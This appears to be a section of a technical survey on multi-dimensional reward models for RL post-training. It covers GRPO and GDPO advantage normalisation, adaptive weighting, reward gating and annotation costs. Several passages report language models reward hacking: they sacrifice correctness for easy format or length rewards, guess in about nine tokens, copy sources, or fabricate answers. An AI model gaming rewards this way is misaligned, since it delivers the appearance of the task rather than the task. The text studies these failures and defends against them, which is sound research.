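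According to the ODIN paper, ODIN uses the Bradley-Terry loss for both of its heads, but both learn from the same overall labels, and nobody judged the answers separately on length. The second head exists to absorb the unwanted influence of length, so the developer discards it instead of combining it with the first.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphic design, includes a model trained on dimension labels. A small network for each dimension is trained with a Bradley-Terry loss that gives more weight to pairs on which the designers agreed. Another head is trained by classification to predict the share of designers who saw a hallucination in a design. Training alternates between batches for the two losses. The best version correctly predicted 61.1% of the held-out dimension labels, 2.8 points more than the best scalar baseline on a frozen backbone. SMORM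 relies on heads improving each other through shared layers, but the scoring heads in *TASTE* also use frozen features, so alternating the losses gives them little opportunity to do this.

*Robometer* (2026) trains a reward model for robots on both comparisons and absolute labels. Its network takes a video of a robot attempting a task, estimates progress at each frame and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. When the network receives two videos, another head predicts which attempt better follows the instruction. This head learns from comparisons, but it classifies the pair after the network processes both videos together, rather than using the Bradley-Terry formula. When this head replaced a Bradley-Terry loss in a test on unfamiliar data, the measure of how well rewards followed progress rose from 0.862 to 0.948, and the rank correlation for ordering attempts rose from 0.325 to 0.655.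 *Robometer* attributes the improvement to joint processing, which lets the network compare the videos directly, whereas Bradley-Terry training scores each video separately and connects the scores only in the loss. The progress head can still score one video, so robots receive a reward for a single attempt.

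## How the reward signal reaches the policy

SMORM, ArmoRM and VL-MDR compute several scores for an answer, but PPO and GRPO usually receive a single reward for it. Both algorithms convert this reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected and sets the direction and size of the update. The policy can learn about separate dimensions only if the advantage preserves the differences between them.

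### What GRPO discards

Developers who use several rewards normally add them up before GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for brevity. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are again −0.707 and 0.707.

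Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that an answer that earns both points should get more credit than an answer that earns only one. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward before adding them. The table shows the second answer's advantage under both methods, and the first answer's advantage is the same number with the opposite sign. Each profile lists correctness and then brevity.

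| First answer | Second answer | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | [1, 0] | 0 and 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| [0, 0] | [1, 1] | 0 and 2 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| [1, 0] | [1, 1] | 1 and 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| [1, 0] | [0, 1] | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO loses information in two places. Adding up the rewards gives [1, 0] and [0, 1] the same total, and dividing by the standard deviation then removes the size of the gap between totals. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves in general that GRPO cannot distinguish two profiles with the same weighted total. GDPO recovers the size of the gap in the second row but gives no signal about the trade-off in the last row.

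There is also a case for keeping less information when the rewards come from a model trained on comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO, which replaces the scores in a group with their ranks on the grounds that only the order is trustworthy. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 5 might become −1, 0 and 1. This protects the policy from arbitrary scales, but it also discards the differences between Bradley-Terry scores, which estimate how consistently people prefer one answer to another.

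### Normalising each dimension first

For an answer with rewards $r_1$ to $r_K$, GDPO first computes

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \frac{r_k - m_k}{s_k}$$

where $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, and $w_k$ is a weight that the developer chooses. It then subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation, so that updates do not grow as developers add rewards. Without this last step, some of the runs by Liu and colleagues failed to converge.

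The result is still one number per answer. Within a group, the formula is a weighted sum with a weight of $w_k/s_k$ on each reward, so answers with different rewards can still get the same total. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They say that GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0 and GDPO does not. But the normalised values are 0.577, 0.577 and −1.155 for the first reward and the opposite for the second, so with equal weights every sum is 0.

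Dividing by $s_k$ also gives rare outcomes more influence. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, 15 are short enough, and the one overlong answer is correct. That answer and a short, incorrect one both have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −2.78 to the correct answer and −0.72 to the incorrect one, so it favours the incorrect answer.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with rewards computed by fixed rules, so their results involve neither a ranking loss nor a regression. In one task, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs with GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 32.8% and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation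 also preserves the size of the gap between totals, but it gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers.

In another task, models solved mathematics problems and received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit.

| Model and length reward | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
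|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, plain | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, plain | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, plain | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, conditioned | 55.4% / 85.6% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in every row, and its answers exceeded the limit less often. The largest lead, 6.3 points, is about two of the 30 problems in this edition of AIME. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO was slightly more accurate in 4 of 12 comparisons. With the plain length reward, both methods made every model less accurate on AIME.

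The conditioned reward in the last row gives the point for length only to correct answers. Liu and colleagues introduced it because cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. With the conditioned reward, GDPO was the only method that raised accuracy above its starting level. In a coding task with a third reward, for programs that run without errors, GDPO produced fewer faulty programs and fewer overlong answers than GRPO, but its programs passed almost the same share of tests.

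Results from other work on normalising each reward separately are mixed. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO favours rewards with high variance. Its method normalises each reward separately but omits GDPO's batch step, and the paper reports that this consistently avoids reward hacking in translation and instruction following. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a small model partly on its own certainty about its answers. The model's accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and then gradually fell with a simple combination of the rewards.

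Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports four failed runs of his own version of the method on a search agent with five rewards. He blames correlations between the rewards, which he thinks made their gradients conflict. That could explain a conflict between accuracy and search cost, since more searching increases both, but not why rewards that rise together, such as accuracy and the use of sources, would cancel out. One run also crashed and another ran out of memory, so the failures may have other causes. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a correction for correlated rewards, but when combined with GDPO it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so the relative credit of the answers doesn't change.

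### Weights that change during training

A policy can also neglect a dimension because another is easier to improve. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in mathematics training with three rewards, written here as [accuracy, format, length]. With equal weights, [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] both total 1, so GRPO treats a correct answer in the wrong format the same as a wrong answer in the right format. A wrong answer that is short and well formatted, [0, 1, 1], totals 2 and scores higher than a correct answer that fails the other two criteria. As the policy writes more such wrong answers, fewer groups contain a correct one. If every answer in a group is wrong, the accuracy reward has no effect on the update.

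Their Qwen3-4B run shows how quickly this can happen. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The answers also became far shorter than the 2,800 tokens allowed for a full length reward. Shorter answers still had an advantage because they were less likely to reach the 3,000-token cutoff before completing the required format.

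Yuan and colleagues' remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. With their settings for mathematics, the weight on reward $i$ is

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}, \qquad S_i = \operatorname{softplus}\bigl(5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\bigr), \quad V_i = 1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}, \quad P_i = \operatorname{softplus}(-5\Delta_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is a running average of the reward, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of these averages, $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation, and $\Delta_i$ is the latest change in its average. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, is always positive and rises with $z$. The full formula adds 0.001 to the $\mu_i$ in the denominator to avoid division by zero. A reward therefore gains weight when its average is below the others, when it varies a lot relative to its average, and when it has stopped improving.

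Suppose accuracy averages 0.09, format and length each average 0.94, every reward is either 0 or 1, and none of the averages is changing. Then $S$ is 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for the other two, and $V$ is 4.14 for accuracy and 1.25 for the other two. The weights are 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 each for format and length. The profile [0, 1, 1] now has a weighted reward of 0.13 and [1, 0, 0] has 2.87, so the policy is training almost entirely on accuracy.

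The table gives the results with Qwen3-4B, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. DRBO is an earlier method for adjusting weights, shown in the version that favours rewards that have recently improved.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
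| GRPO, AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| GDPO, AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 |
| PPO, fixed weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| PPO, AMRP | 57.8 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 55.5 |

With GRPO, adaptive weights raised accuracy from 37.5 to 60.7 but lowered the equal-weight mean of all criteria from 75.4 to 66.8. The policy trained with fixed weights did better on the objective it was given, and DRBO did better still. The paper describes AMRP as improving the balance between rewards. In this experiment, it mostly shifted the trade-off towards accuracy, which is an improvement only for a developer who would give accuracy more than an equal weight. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower format and length scores to the harder problems, whose long solutions may reach the token limit.

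Identical totals alone do not explain the drop in accuracy to 37.5 under GRPO. PPO also sums the rewards, so [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] get the same total, yet with fixed weights it kept accuracy at 54.3. GRPO's normalisation may have made the problem worse, or the policy may have learned format and length too slowly under PPO to damage accuracy.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) points out that normalisation can cancel the weight on an easy reward. If no response in a group solves the problem and the weight on format is 0.1, each response's total is either 0 or 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1, so lowering the format weight has no effect in such groups. If a policy solved each problem 9% of the time, 47% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. The same limit applies to AMRP's weights when it runs on GRPO.

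Fixed weights that favour accuracy were less effective than adaptive ones. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so that [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 1] both total 1.5, and accuracy reached 45.9. Giving AMRP the same preference throughout training raised accuracy to 60.2. They call this the best of the three ways to use the preference, but AMRP without the preference scored 60.7.

These are single runs, and the other settings that Yuan and colleagues tried for AMRP gave accuracies from 54.5 to 59.1. The reported setting is the best of those tried, so the size of its lead may be partly due to chance, although even the worst setting beat DRBO. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, AMRP raised accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6 and the mean of all three criteria from 70.5 to 71.0.

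The researchers also trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with automatic scores for correctness and citations. AMRP improved both scores on this task. With Llama-3.1-8B, correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. In one failure, the documents named the right person, Rob Davies, and the model cited the relevant source, but its answer described a government department without naming him.

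Learned reward-model scores gave much smaller gains. ArmoRM scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Its attribute scores come from regression, so the experiment does not test a per-dimension ranking loss. The mean of the three scores, on a 0–100 scale, rose from 78.9 with fixed weights to 79.5 with AMRP for Qwen3-4B, and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains to the strong correlation between the scores, which leaves little imbalance to correct. ArmoRM also graded the final answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would also score higher.

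### Rewards for parts of an answer

An advantage can also lose information about where in an answer a problem occurs. GRPO normally applies the same advantage to every token, so a true sentence in a mostly false answer gets the same advantage as the false ones. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave PPO separate rewards for separate parts of the text.

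In one study, annotators marked errors in answers to factual questions, and the researchers trained three reward models on the annotations. One checks each part of a sentence for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, another checks each sentence for factual errors, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. The relevance and factuality models are classifiers that return 1 for no error and −1 for an error. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss only for the completeness model, which they trained on comparisons derived from the annotations.

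The policy receives each reward at the last token of the text being scored. Suppose three sentences earn 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for factuality. An ordinary reward model would assign the total, 0.5, at the end. PPO credits each token with the rewards from that token onward, so, ignoring discounting and the value function, the first and third sentences each get 0.5, while the second, which is false, gets 0.

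An experiment on toxic language isolates the effect of this timing because it has only one dimension. A classifier scored the toxicity of the text from 0 to 1 after every sentence, and each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the score. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the same total as a single reward for the whole text. But the most toxic of four attempts scored 0.081 on average with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward, and sentence rewards also produced more fluent text.

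On the factual questions, Wu and colleagues compared their policy with one trained on overall labels. Human judges preferred the first policy's answers in 30.5% of cases, preferred the second's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The first policy had a clearer advantage on completeness, at 19.5% against 9.5%. The two methods differ in their dimensions, labels and reward timing, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped. The completeness model was also more accurate on its own comparisons (70.9%) than the overall model was on overall preferences (57.2%).

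The same problem also affects agents that act over many turns. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, objects that GDPO adds up the rewards for all turns before normalising them, so a high reward on one turn can offset a low reward on another. The paper's method assigns credit to individual turns as well as to the whole conversation. The paper also notes that GDPO treats safety as one reward among several. If a conversation has normalised rewards of 0.9 and 0.9 for performance and −1.5 for a safety violation, its total advantage before the batch step is still positive, at 0.3, so training may make the violation more likely.

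### Preference optimisation without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, but it still reduces each answer to one score. It treats

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

as the answer's reward and puts the difference between two such rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss. Image generators can learn this way too. Suppose image A is more attractive, image B matches the prompt better, and a labeller prefers A overall. DPO then makes A more likely and B less likely, which also teaches the generator to move away from B's closer match to the prompt.

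Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, avoid this by giving the generator the result on each dimension as an extra input. The outcome vector $\gamma$ contains 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. For A against B, with attractiveness first, it is (1, −1). If $h(y, \gamma)$ is the DPO reward of image $y$ when the model receives $\gamma$, the loss for the pair is

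$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(h(A,\gamma) - h(B,\gamma)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(h(B,-\gamma) - h(A,-\gamma)\bigr)$$

The model learns to favour A when the input specifies a win on attractiveness and a loss on matching the prompt, and B when it specifies the reverse. Swapping A and B leaves the training loss unchanged, so it does not depend on the overall label. After training, a user can request a win on both dimensions when generating an image, and can set the balance between them by strengthening the request on one.

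Jang and colleagues show that a model with enough capacity would learn an implicit reward of $\sum_i w_i \gamma_i r_i$, in which requested wins add to the reward and requested losses subtract from it. They found that easy dimensions could dominate training, so they randomly set entries of $\gamma$ to 0. A 0 can therefore stand for either a tie or a missing label.

The researchers report better results than existing methods on two image generators, using 18% of the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3% for SDXL. They also report that their method, trained only on pairs with conflicting dimensions, which a scalar loss handles worst, did better than standard DPO trained on randomly chosen pairs. The experiments do not cover language models, for which the paper describes other approaches, such as merging the weights of separately trained models or putting reward scores in the prompt during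 supervised training.

### Extra dimensions as safeguards and as targets

Adding a reward dimension can stop the policy from exploiting the others. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing one of their three rewards at a time. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of text that the reward models classified as error-free, and completeness is the average score.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
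|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long passages from its sources, which raised its completeness score. Without the factuality reward, it gave direct answers but often made them up. Each reward therefore discouraged a different kind of reward hacking. SMORM's reward-hacking tests are consistent with this, although its attribute scores helped by training the shared backbone and did not have to be included in the reward.

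Li and colleagues show the opposite effect. They trained models on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for answers under 200 tokens. In a separate test, they replaced the length reward with a deliberately bad one that favored negative final answers, though only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of four attempts and, for the first test, the average length of its answers.

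| Training reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Constraint with an adjustable weight | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
| Extra reward only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

When the correctness and brevity rewards were added with equal weight, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. This follows from the expected rewards. If a careful solution is too long for the brevity reward and correct 30% of the time, it earns 0.3 on average, while a short guess always earns at least 1. Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of GRPO with two pass-or-fail rewards, that training ends with the easier behaviour whenever success on either reward counts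 equally. Whether that is reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If the developer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, and no answer can be both correct and brief, the guess is the worse choice when the careful solution succeeds more than one time in nine.

MO-GRPO failed here, although its paper reports that it avoids reward hacking. Normalising each reward stops a high-variance reward from dominating, but it does not stop the policy from optimising an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. The GDPO experiments had the same imbalance between easy and hard rewards, but accuracy partly recovered after the length reward reached its maximum. Their limit of 4,000 tokens was enough to solve most problems, while 200 tokens often was not.

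The last row in the table uses trust-anchored gating, the method that Li and colleagues propose. With $R_P$ for correctness and $R_A$ for the extra reward, it sets the total to

$$R = R_P \, \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, a correct and brief answer earns 1, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and a wrong one earns 0. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to the conditioned length reward in the GDPO paper, because the two totals differ only by a factor of 2, which the normalisation removes. The rule lowered accuracy by 5.3 points compared with training on correctness alone, and shortened the answers by 44%. In a test that rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, the plain sum led the policy to exploit both extra rewards, while gating suppressed the negative answers and kept some of the benefit of brevity.

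Li and colleagues choose which reward comes first by training the policy briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves it least from its starting point. They prefer little movement because exploiting a loophole usually requires behaviour that the original model almost never showed. This test selected correctness in every experiment. It could fail with a reward that the policy can hardly learn, since that would also cause little movement.

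All the rewards in these gating experiments are pass-or-fail checks. To gate on a Bradley-Terry score for correctness, a developer would first have to choose a threshold for counting an answer as correct. That threshold would have the same weakness as Llama 2's safety threshold, because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts.

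## Data requirements and label quality

A developer could set a correctness threshold by asking people whether each answer is correct, but every extra question adds to the cost of the data. The simplest way to estimate that cost is to count judgements. An overall label takes one judgement per pair, and labels on five dimensions take five. A HelpSteer2 annotator, who grades both answers on five attributes and then compares them, makes eleven. With 12,000 judgements, a developer could collect overall labels for 12,000 pairs, dimension labels for 2,400 pairs, or all eleven HelpSteer2 judgements for about 1,090 pairs. NVIDIA also asked for three to five annotators per pair, which raises the total to 33 to 55 judgements per pair.

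### Time and money

Annotation time grows more slowly than the number of labels collected per example, because annotators spend much of their time reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult query, and 455 seconds (9% longer) when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked.

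Suppose reading a pair takes 50 seconds and answering each question takes 6. One label then takes 56 seconds and five labels take 80, so in the time needed to collect 12,000 overall labels, evaluators could give five labels each to 8,400 pairs. They could cover only 2,400 pairs if every label took the full 56 seconds. That figure is realistic for an ordinary conversation, as *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) measured averages of 56 and 57 seconds for judgements on harmlessness and helpfulness. Explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards took evaluators about five times as long as the judgement itself.

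Ratings may take longer than comparisons. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people spent an average of 27.3 seconds per item rating paintings and 10.7 seconds comparing them. The study was small, and the difference may be smaller for text because both tasks would require reading.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates the cost of an annotated preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70, or $1,200 to $8,400 for 12,000 pairs. Specialists can cost more. The designers who labelled *TASTE* earned about $90 an hour and worked 13 or 16 hours each. If they made every comparison in the protocol, each judgement took about 24 seconds and cost about $0.60. Five designers judged every pair, so one pair on one dimension cost about $3.

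### How much information an extra label carries

An answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. Two labels carry two bits only if they are unrelated. If a correctness label and a clarity label each favour the first answer half the time and agree on 90% of pairs, together they carry

$$1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 = 1.47 \text{ bits}$$

The clarity label therefore adds 0.47 bits to the information in the correctness label. It would add 0.81 bits if the labels agreed on 75% of pairs, and only 0.08 if they agreed on 99%. A developer who can label only two dimensions gets more information from correctness and brevity, which often conflict, than from two qualities that usually go together.

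Labeling mistakes count as information in these figures. Two people who judge the same pairs on correctness, each making independent mistakes on 5.3% of them, will also agree 90% of the time. The extra 0.47 bits would then come entirely from their errors, although a repeated label can still help to correct the original one. Asking several people about the same dimension helps distinguish labeling errors from real differences between dimensions. If annotators almost always agree on correctness and almost always agree on clarity, a 10% difference between the two dimensions is probably real.

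If the labels agree on 90% of pairs, a set of 2,400 pairs contains only about 240 on which they conflict, and these help keep the two heads from becoming nearly identical.

### How error depends on the number of pairs

A simple case shows what a smaller sample costs. Suppose the backbone is fixed and a linear head has to learn $D$ weights from $n$ independent comparisons. For large samples, the theory of maximum likelihood gives the approximate spread of the estimated weights $\hat u$ as

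$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat u) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d))\,zz^\top\bigr]\Bigr)^{-1}$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the two answers' representations and $d$ is the true score difference. When most pairs are close, $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$ is about 1/4. The typical error in a predicted score difference, measured as a root mean square, is then

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat u^\top z - u^\top z)^2\bigr]} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

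With 100 weights, the error is 0.41 for 2,400 pairs and 0.18 for 12,000. When the predicted preference is near 50%, these errors change it by 10.2 and 4.6 percentage points. Five times as many pairs therefore reduce the error only by a factor of 2.24. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, so it would underestimate the error for a dataset that reuses the same answers in many pairs.

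Shared features can make up for the smaller sample. If training on all five dimensions produces a representation in which each head needs only 20 weights, the error with 2,400 pairs falls to 0.18, the same as for 100 weights and 12,000 pairs. In this simple model, the number of weights per head has to shrink by the same factor as the number of pairs to keep the error the same. The backbone must also learn those features from the available labels, and correlated labels on the same pairs provide less information than labels on new pairs. If the dimensions need conflicting features, sharing may not help.

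The 12,000 pairs are usually the better choice for a developer who needs only the overall order. A developer who expects to change the trade-off between dimensions later needs some labels on each dimension, even if each score is less precise.

### Agreement between labellers

The calculation so far treats every label as equally good. *HelpSteer2-Preference* measures agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Its quadratic version penalises large disagreements more heavily, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1.

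For the raw preferences, kappa was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed the 10% of pairs for which even those three differed by more than 2 points. For example, judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which still span 4 points, so the pair is discarded. These steps raised kappa to 0.843. Removing another 22% of pairs, whose average preference rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs.

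Keeping only the most similar judgements would raise kappa even if annotators answered at random. If five annotators give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the procedure keeps the last three and records a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five preferred the first. The filtered kappa measures how consistent the remaining judgements are with each other, but the raw kappa is a better guide to how often a new annotator would agree with them. Earlier results from the same study suggest that filtering can still help training.

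Annotators may agree more when a question covers only one quality. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, but only 61.65% of overall labels. Researchers who checked the labels' quality approved at least 90% of the helpfulness and safety labels and less than 80% of the overall ones.

If every pair has one correct answer and all workers are equally accurate, these agreement rates imply accuracies of about 81% for helpfulness, 79% for safety and 74% for the overall label. A helpfulness label then gives 0.29 bits of information about the correct answer, compared with 0.17 for an overall label. Workers also disagree about how to weigh helpfulness against safety, so an overall comparison may have no single correct answer. Still, the estimate suggests that separate labels lose less information to noise than the same number of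 overall labels, a difference that counting judgements would miss.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides both kinds of label on a larger scale. Its 166,800 preference labels include separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and single judgements in which the annotator weighs one against the other. It also has 265,000 question-answer pairs labelled for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. These absolute labels can set a zero point, as in Safe RLHF.

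### Designers' rankings in *TASTE*

*TASTE* measures agreement separately for each of nine criteria. Five professional designers compared AI-generated posters, logos and other designs on overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography quality. Five others judged overall preference and whether the colours, layout and text matched a detailed description. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, and four image generators each produced one design per prompt. The protocol called for six comparisons per prompt, which the researchers converted into a ranking.

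The designers' agreement was low but better than chance on every criterion. Two designers ordered a pair the same way about 55% of the time on colour harmony and 61% of the time on whether the text matched the description. All five agreed on 17.3% of pairs, compared with the 6.25% expected from random choices. They split 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

The paper argues that this disagreement comes from individual variation around a weak common order rather than from groups with different tastes, because majority preferences formed cycles no more often than random rankings would. But if three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite ranking, the three win every vote and the majority preferences contain no cycles. The low cycle rates therefore do not rule out a divided population like the one in the earlier 60% example.

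The small networks described earlier, one per dimension, use features from a frozen image-and-text encoder and learn from the designers' votes with this Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -a\,\bigl[s \log \sigma(\tau d) + (1-s)\log\bigl(1 - \sigma(\tau d)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the share of designers who chose the first image, $d$ is its score minus the other's, $\tau$ is a learned scale and $a$ is larger when more designers agree. Suppose $a$ is the share in the majority and $\tau$ is 1. When the two scores are equal, a unanimous pair pushes them apart with a force of 0.5, a 4–1 pair with 0.24 and a 3–2 pair with 0.06. Without the agreement weight, the forces would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

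The researchers entered each designer's vote as a separate training example, which they say gives about five times as much independent gradient signal. However, the five losses add up to five times the loss on the vote share $s$, so separate entries give no more information about the pair than $s$ does.

The table shows accuracy at predicting the majority choice. In the basic model, each network scores one image at a time. The joint version takes both images as input to predict the choice between them, and the prompted version adds the name of the criterion to the text input.

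| Model | All pairs | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 58.3% | 67.7% | 56.4% | 55.8% |
| Separate scores, prompted | 58.0% | 68.5% | 58.4% | 52.9% |
| Joint comparison | 61.1% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| Joint comparison, prompted | 58.6% | 62.9% | 55.2% | 59.9% |

Joint comparison improved accuracy most on the pairs with the least reliable labels and reduced it on the unanimous pairs. A model that had learned more about the designers' shared preferences should have improved on the unanimous pairs too. The dataset has only 4,320 pairs, and the researchers compared several configurations on the validation set, so chance may explain part of the gain. Like the General Preference Model, the joint version does not score images individually.

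The paper compares these results with a human ceiling of 74.1%, which it describes as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. However, the calculation includes the designer's own vote in the majority. When that vote is removed from a 3–2 pair, a designer from the larger group faces a 2–2 tie, and one from the smaller group faces a 3–1 majority for the other image. If ties count as half correct, a designer matches the other four only 30% of the time on such pairs and about 60% of the time overall. The model's 61.1% is measured against the majority of all five designers, so neither human figure is an exact ceiling for it, but 74.1% makes the remaining gap look larger than it probably is.

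Fine-tuning the encoder on this small dataset reduced accuracy to 52.8%. Because each criterion uses different prompts, a developer cannot directly measure how often colour harmony and typography favour different designs, which they would need to know to estimate what each extra label adds.

The designers also gave absolute labels, marking each image in the two overall-preference sets for hallucinations (content that the prompt did not ask for). The share of images marked as having major hallucinations ranged from 3% to 26%, depending on the designer. The designers agreed slightly less on these labels than on the rankings of the same images.

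### When only one of the labels is wrong

A low average agreement rate does not show which labels to check. The self-influence measure from the earlier influence-function study by Wang and colleagues can help. For their regression model, which has a linear head and a squared-error loss, they approximate it as

$$S_k = (r_k - g_k)^2 \, \lVert h \rVert^2$$

The representation $h$ is the same for every dimension of a video, so if the video has high self-influence on text alignment but not on visual quality, the difference comes entirely from the model's prediction errors.

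Wang and colleagues selected the 0.5% of videos with the highest self-influence on each of the five dimensions. Together, the five sets contained 2.14% of the data, compared with 0.5% if they had been identical and about 2.48% if they had been independent. Most of the suspicious labels were therefore suspicious on only one dimension.

To test whether self-influence detects labeling mistakes, the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels on one dimension at a time. A corrupted label had higher self-influence than an intact one in 95.6% to 99.0% of random comparisons, depending on the dimension. Random errors are probably easier to detect than real ones, though, since annotators often make the same mistake on similar videos and the model can learn it.

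A manual check of the 1% of videos with the highest self-influence on text alignment gives more realistic evidence. Annotators had given 84.8% of these videos the lowest possible rating, although many matched most of the prompt. One, for example, showed a knight riding through fog, as requested. After the researchers corrected these ratings and retrained the model, its rank correlation with human ratings on text alignment, multiplied by 100, rose from 50.61 to 51.62. The correlations for the other dimensions changed by at most 0.32.

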